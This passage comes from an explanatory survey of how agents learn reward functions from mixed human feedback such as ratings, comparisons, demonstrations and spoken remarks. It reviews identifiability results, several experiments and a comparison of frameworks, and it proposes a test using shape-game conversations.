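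This confusion is harmless while the robot stays in the same house, because the same trips are best for both owners. Skalse and colleagues therefore count a source as good enough for an application if the reward functions it cannot distinguish all lead to the same result there. They find that most sources are good enough for identifying the best behaviour in a fixed environment.

Reward functions that fit the same data equally well can disagree once the environment changes. Suppose a faulty wheel means that turning left takes the robot to the hall half the time and the kitchen half the time, and it has no surer way into either room. An owner who values the two arrivals at 2 and −2 then behaves like one who values both at 0, since the average is 0 either way. Once someone repairs the wheel, turning left always leads to the hall, which is worth 2 to one owner and 0 to the other. Skalse and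 colleagues prove that, for actions whose outcomes have changed in this way, the reward functions that fitted the old data can imply any value. The result requires rewards that can depend on where an action leads, and it covers every source of data that reveals only average values.

Two types of feedback together narrow down the reward function more than either does alone if each can be used to distinguish some reward functions that the other can't. Skalse and colleagues note that, when the environment is fixed, most of the sources they studied fail to distinguish much the same reward functions, so data from several environments may help more than another type of feedback from the same one.

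They did not study speech, and descriptions seem to be a different kind of source. The remark "I don't mind the hall" can distinguish between owners whom no demonstrated trip to the living room could tell apart. But it doesn't show whether the owner prefers the living room to the kitchen, which one demonstration would. The best argument for combining kinds of feedback is that each can reveal preferences another cannot, regardless of how reliable each is.

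Another of their results is that an agent learns more from the comparisons of a person who sometimes errs than from those of one who never does, because the error rate shows how close two options are in value. If a person with reliability β = 1 picks one option 95% of the time, that option is worth about 3 more than the other. An agent that wrongly assumed β = 3 would conclude that the difference was only about 1, however many comparisons it collected.

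### Facts mixed in with wishes

An owner who says "Don't charge in the kitchen" may dislike having the robot there, or may know that the kitchen socket is broken. The robot should charge elsewhere in both cases, but if the owner later mentions that an electrician has fixed the socket, only the first reason still applies. A robot that recorded only a low value for the kitchen can't use this news to revise it, because the news is neither praise nor criticism.

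To use remarks about how the world works, which the regression leaves out, an agent needs a second unknown, g, for those facts, and has to infer w and g together:

P(w, g | u) ∝ P(u | w, g) × P(w) × P(g).

One instruction can make two explanations more likely at once, and a later remark can settle which was true. A common scale of approval cannot represent this kind of information.

HELiX avoids this problem in principle. Its hypotheses are texts, so a single hypothesis can state both that the owner likes the kitchen and that the socket there is dead. However, its guarantee covers only tasks in which one choice doesn't affect the next, and facts about batteries and distances matter most in tasks where it does.

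### What happened when researchers mixed the types

The broadest experiment is also the furthest from conversation. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, generated six types of feedback by computer for ten simulated tasks, which included walking, driving and moving objects with a robot arm:

- ratings from 1 to 10;
- comparisons between two stretches of behaviour;
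- demonstrations;
- corrections;
- descriptions;
- comparisons between two descriptions.

A "description" here was the average reward of a cluster of similar situations and actions. It corresponds to a teacher who gives every small region of the task an exact numerical score and never mentions a feature.

Metz and colleagues write all six types of feedback in the form of Jeon and colleagues' reward-rational choice, but taken literally, that formula doesn't work for ratings. The person's options are the numbers from 1 to 10, and Metz and colleagues ground all of them in the behaviour being rated, so all ten have the same reward. The formula then makes a rating of 2 as probable as a rating of 9 whatever the person wants, and the agent learns nothing from it. In practice, Metz and colleagues used two training rules, fitting the number directly for ratings and descriptions, and predicting which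 of two behaviours the person would prefer for the other types.

Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of six types of feedback, and agents trained on these models often did well. Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally gave the best results, though demonstrations did better in a swimming task. The strong results for descriptions are weak evidence about descriptive speech, given what the simulated descriptions contained. To combine the types, the researchers averaged the six models' predictions, and in a second version they gave more weight to models that were less uncertain. In a task where a two-legged simulated cheetah had to run, the combination matched the best single type and clearly beat the average result of the six types. In a walking task it did no better than that average, and sometimes worse. Weighting by uncertainty did not fix this,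 and Metz and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty estimates may have been poor.

In earlier trials on the running task, Metz and colleagues found that the models' outputs were on different scales, so they subtracted each model's running average and divided by its standard deviation before combining them. This forces the models onto one scale. Suppose one model gives three actions 4, 5 and 6, and another gives them −100, 0 and 100. After the adjustment both give −1.2, 0 and 1.2, and if the small differences in the first model were only noise, the noise now counts as much as the second model's differences. In those trials, every pair of feedback types without corrections did better than either type alone, while adding corrections, the weakest type there, tended to make the result worse. Knowing which type to leave out requires a rough idea of the weights, and Metz and colleagues got that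 idea by testing the combinations against a true reward, which a household robot would not have.

Mehta and Losey avoided the question of scale by converting every kind of feedback into rankings. A person can guide a robot arm through a task, push it while it moves, or rank several of its attempts, in any order. A neural network learns to score what the person did above similar movements that the program generates, so demonstrations and pushes become the same sort of evidence. The network needs no list of features. In simulations and a study with real users, the method learned tasks more accurately than older systems that used only two of the three types, particularly on tasks those systems' designers had not foreseen. Participants also preferred working with it. However, a ranking does not show how much better one movement is than another, and someone still has to decide how much a demonstration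 should count against a ranking during training.

A third solution is to convert every kind of feedback into one of a few labels. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) does this for a robot learning to avoid side effects such as breaking a vase. The robot can ask for approval, corrections, rankings, demonstrations or the direction of the person's gaze, and it chooses the format by weighing how much it expects to learn against the person's effort. It then converts each answer into a label of no harm, mild harm or severe harm, with penalties of 0, 5 and 10 respectively.

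Converting the answers to a common scale distorts some of them. If the person disapproves of an action without saying how bad it was, the robot records severe harm, so breaking a vase on a carpet, which the paper counts as mild, gets 10 instead of 5. When the robot asks which of two actions is safer and both are safe, the person picks one at random and the robot records the other as unacceptable. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that people always answer accurately, but the conversion would put false labels into the data even then. They tested the method only in simulation.

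Unlike these experiments, the shape game used free speech, and the results of Sumers and colleagues allow a rough check on whether mixing kinds of remark helped. The pragmatic learner's scores on one kind of remark at a time, weighted by how often teachers used each kind, average about 52, against 52.5 on a mixture of all kinds. The literal learner's average is about 38, against 40.5 on the mixture. The learners therefore gained little or nothing from one kind of remark filling gaps in another. This may be because of the game itself or because every kind was given the same noise variance. Nobody ran the experiment with fitted weights, so the cause is unclear.

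### No framework meets all four requirements

The table compares the main frameworks on the four things that a unified treatment would need.

| Framework | Speaker model for all kinds | Rule for combining remarks | Regret bound | Works on free messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER and COACH | No, verdicts only | Adds up the signals | None; COACH has a convergence proof | Only if something else turns words into scores |
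| Regression | Yes, but it takes the topic of a remark as given | Multiplies probabilities, with one noise variance for all | None proved | Yes, in the shape game |
| Reward-rational choice and rational speech acts | Partly; ratings and descriptions fit badly | Multiplies probabilities, usually with one β | None proved | Only with a list of what the speaker could have said |
| Hindsight instruction (LORIL) | No, it models descriptions of behaviour | Treats each description as a fresh draw | Yes, of order √T | Tested on synthetic and template language |
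| HELiX | No, a verifier takes its place | Averages the losses over all remarks | Yes, of order T^(3/4) | Tested on feedback from two games |
| Language model trained on feedback (SDPO) | Implicit | Implicit | None; one proof for an idealised user | Yes |

The two frameworks with regret bounds are also the ones tested on the most restricted language, because both bounds need remarks that depend only on what the agent has just done, by a rule that stays the same from round to round. Conversation constantly breaks this condition, since people avoid repeating themselves and raise their standards over time. A speaker model that allowed for all of this would probably have to be a large language model, and nobody can prove that a language model's probabilities for what people say are accurate enough for a bound to hold. Any such proof would have to start from a fact about people that is still missing.

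### Leaving the combination to a language model

Some researchers would say that no common scale is needed, because a language model processes the whole conversation. It can recognise three exclamations as one compliment, and it can treat "the kitchen socket is broken" as a fact and "stay out of the kitchen" as a wish or a consequence. The larger model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested fixed nearly all planted errors when given a user's remark, although nobody had set a weight for that type of remark. People also combine praise, advice and explanation without assigning a noise variance to each. A weighting implicit in a network is not obviously worse than an explicit one if the explicit one depends on a constant that its designers chose by trial.

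That result concerns single remarks about a single answer, so it doesn't show how to combine several remarks. Nobody has measured how a model weighs ten compliments against one clear statement that squares matter most. QuickLAP makes the weights visible by having a language model supply a noise variance for each remark, but its developers did not test them.

Better interpretation also can't recover information that the feedback doesn't contain. An owner's remarks might fit both a dislike of the agent charging in the kitchen and a dislike of being disturbed at breakfast. An agent that interpreted the remarks perfectly would recognize both possibilities and either ask or charge somewhere that suits both, while an agent that acts on the most natural interpretation will pick one.

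The messages from the 104 pairs who played the shape game could go a long way towards deciding the matter, since the researchers know every teacher's code. Three agents would receive the same messages, and the same language model would read them for all three:

- one reads the whole conversation and simply chooses an action;
- one uses the model to extract the topic and tone of each remark, then runs the regression with a single noise variance;
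- one does the same with a separate scale and noise variance for each kind of remark, fitted on other teachers.

The researchers would then replay the conversations after repeating some messages, changing the proportions of praise and description, and adding true remarks about how the robot steers. They would compare the agents' regret and measure the probability each agent assigns to pink objects gaining points.

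If the agent with fitted weights had clearly lower regret than the one that only reads, the weights would be worth measuring and the case for a common scale would be strong. If the reading agent did as well on both the original and altered conversations, and its stated probabilities were well calibrated, acting well would not require a single statistical model, though proving how much feedback is enough still would. If the reading agent had low regret but unreliable probabilities, it would choose well in the game without a reliable basis for deciding when to ask.
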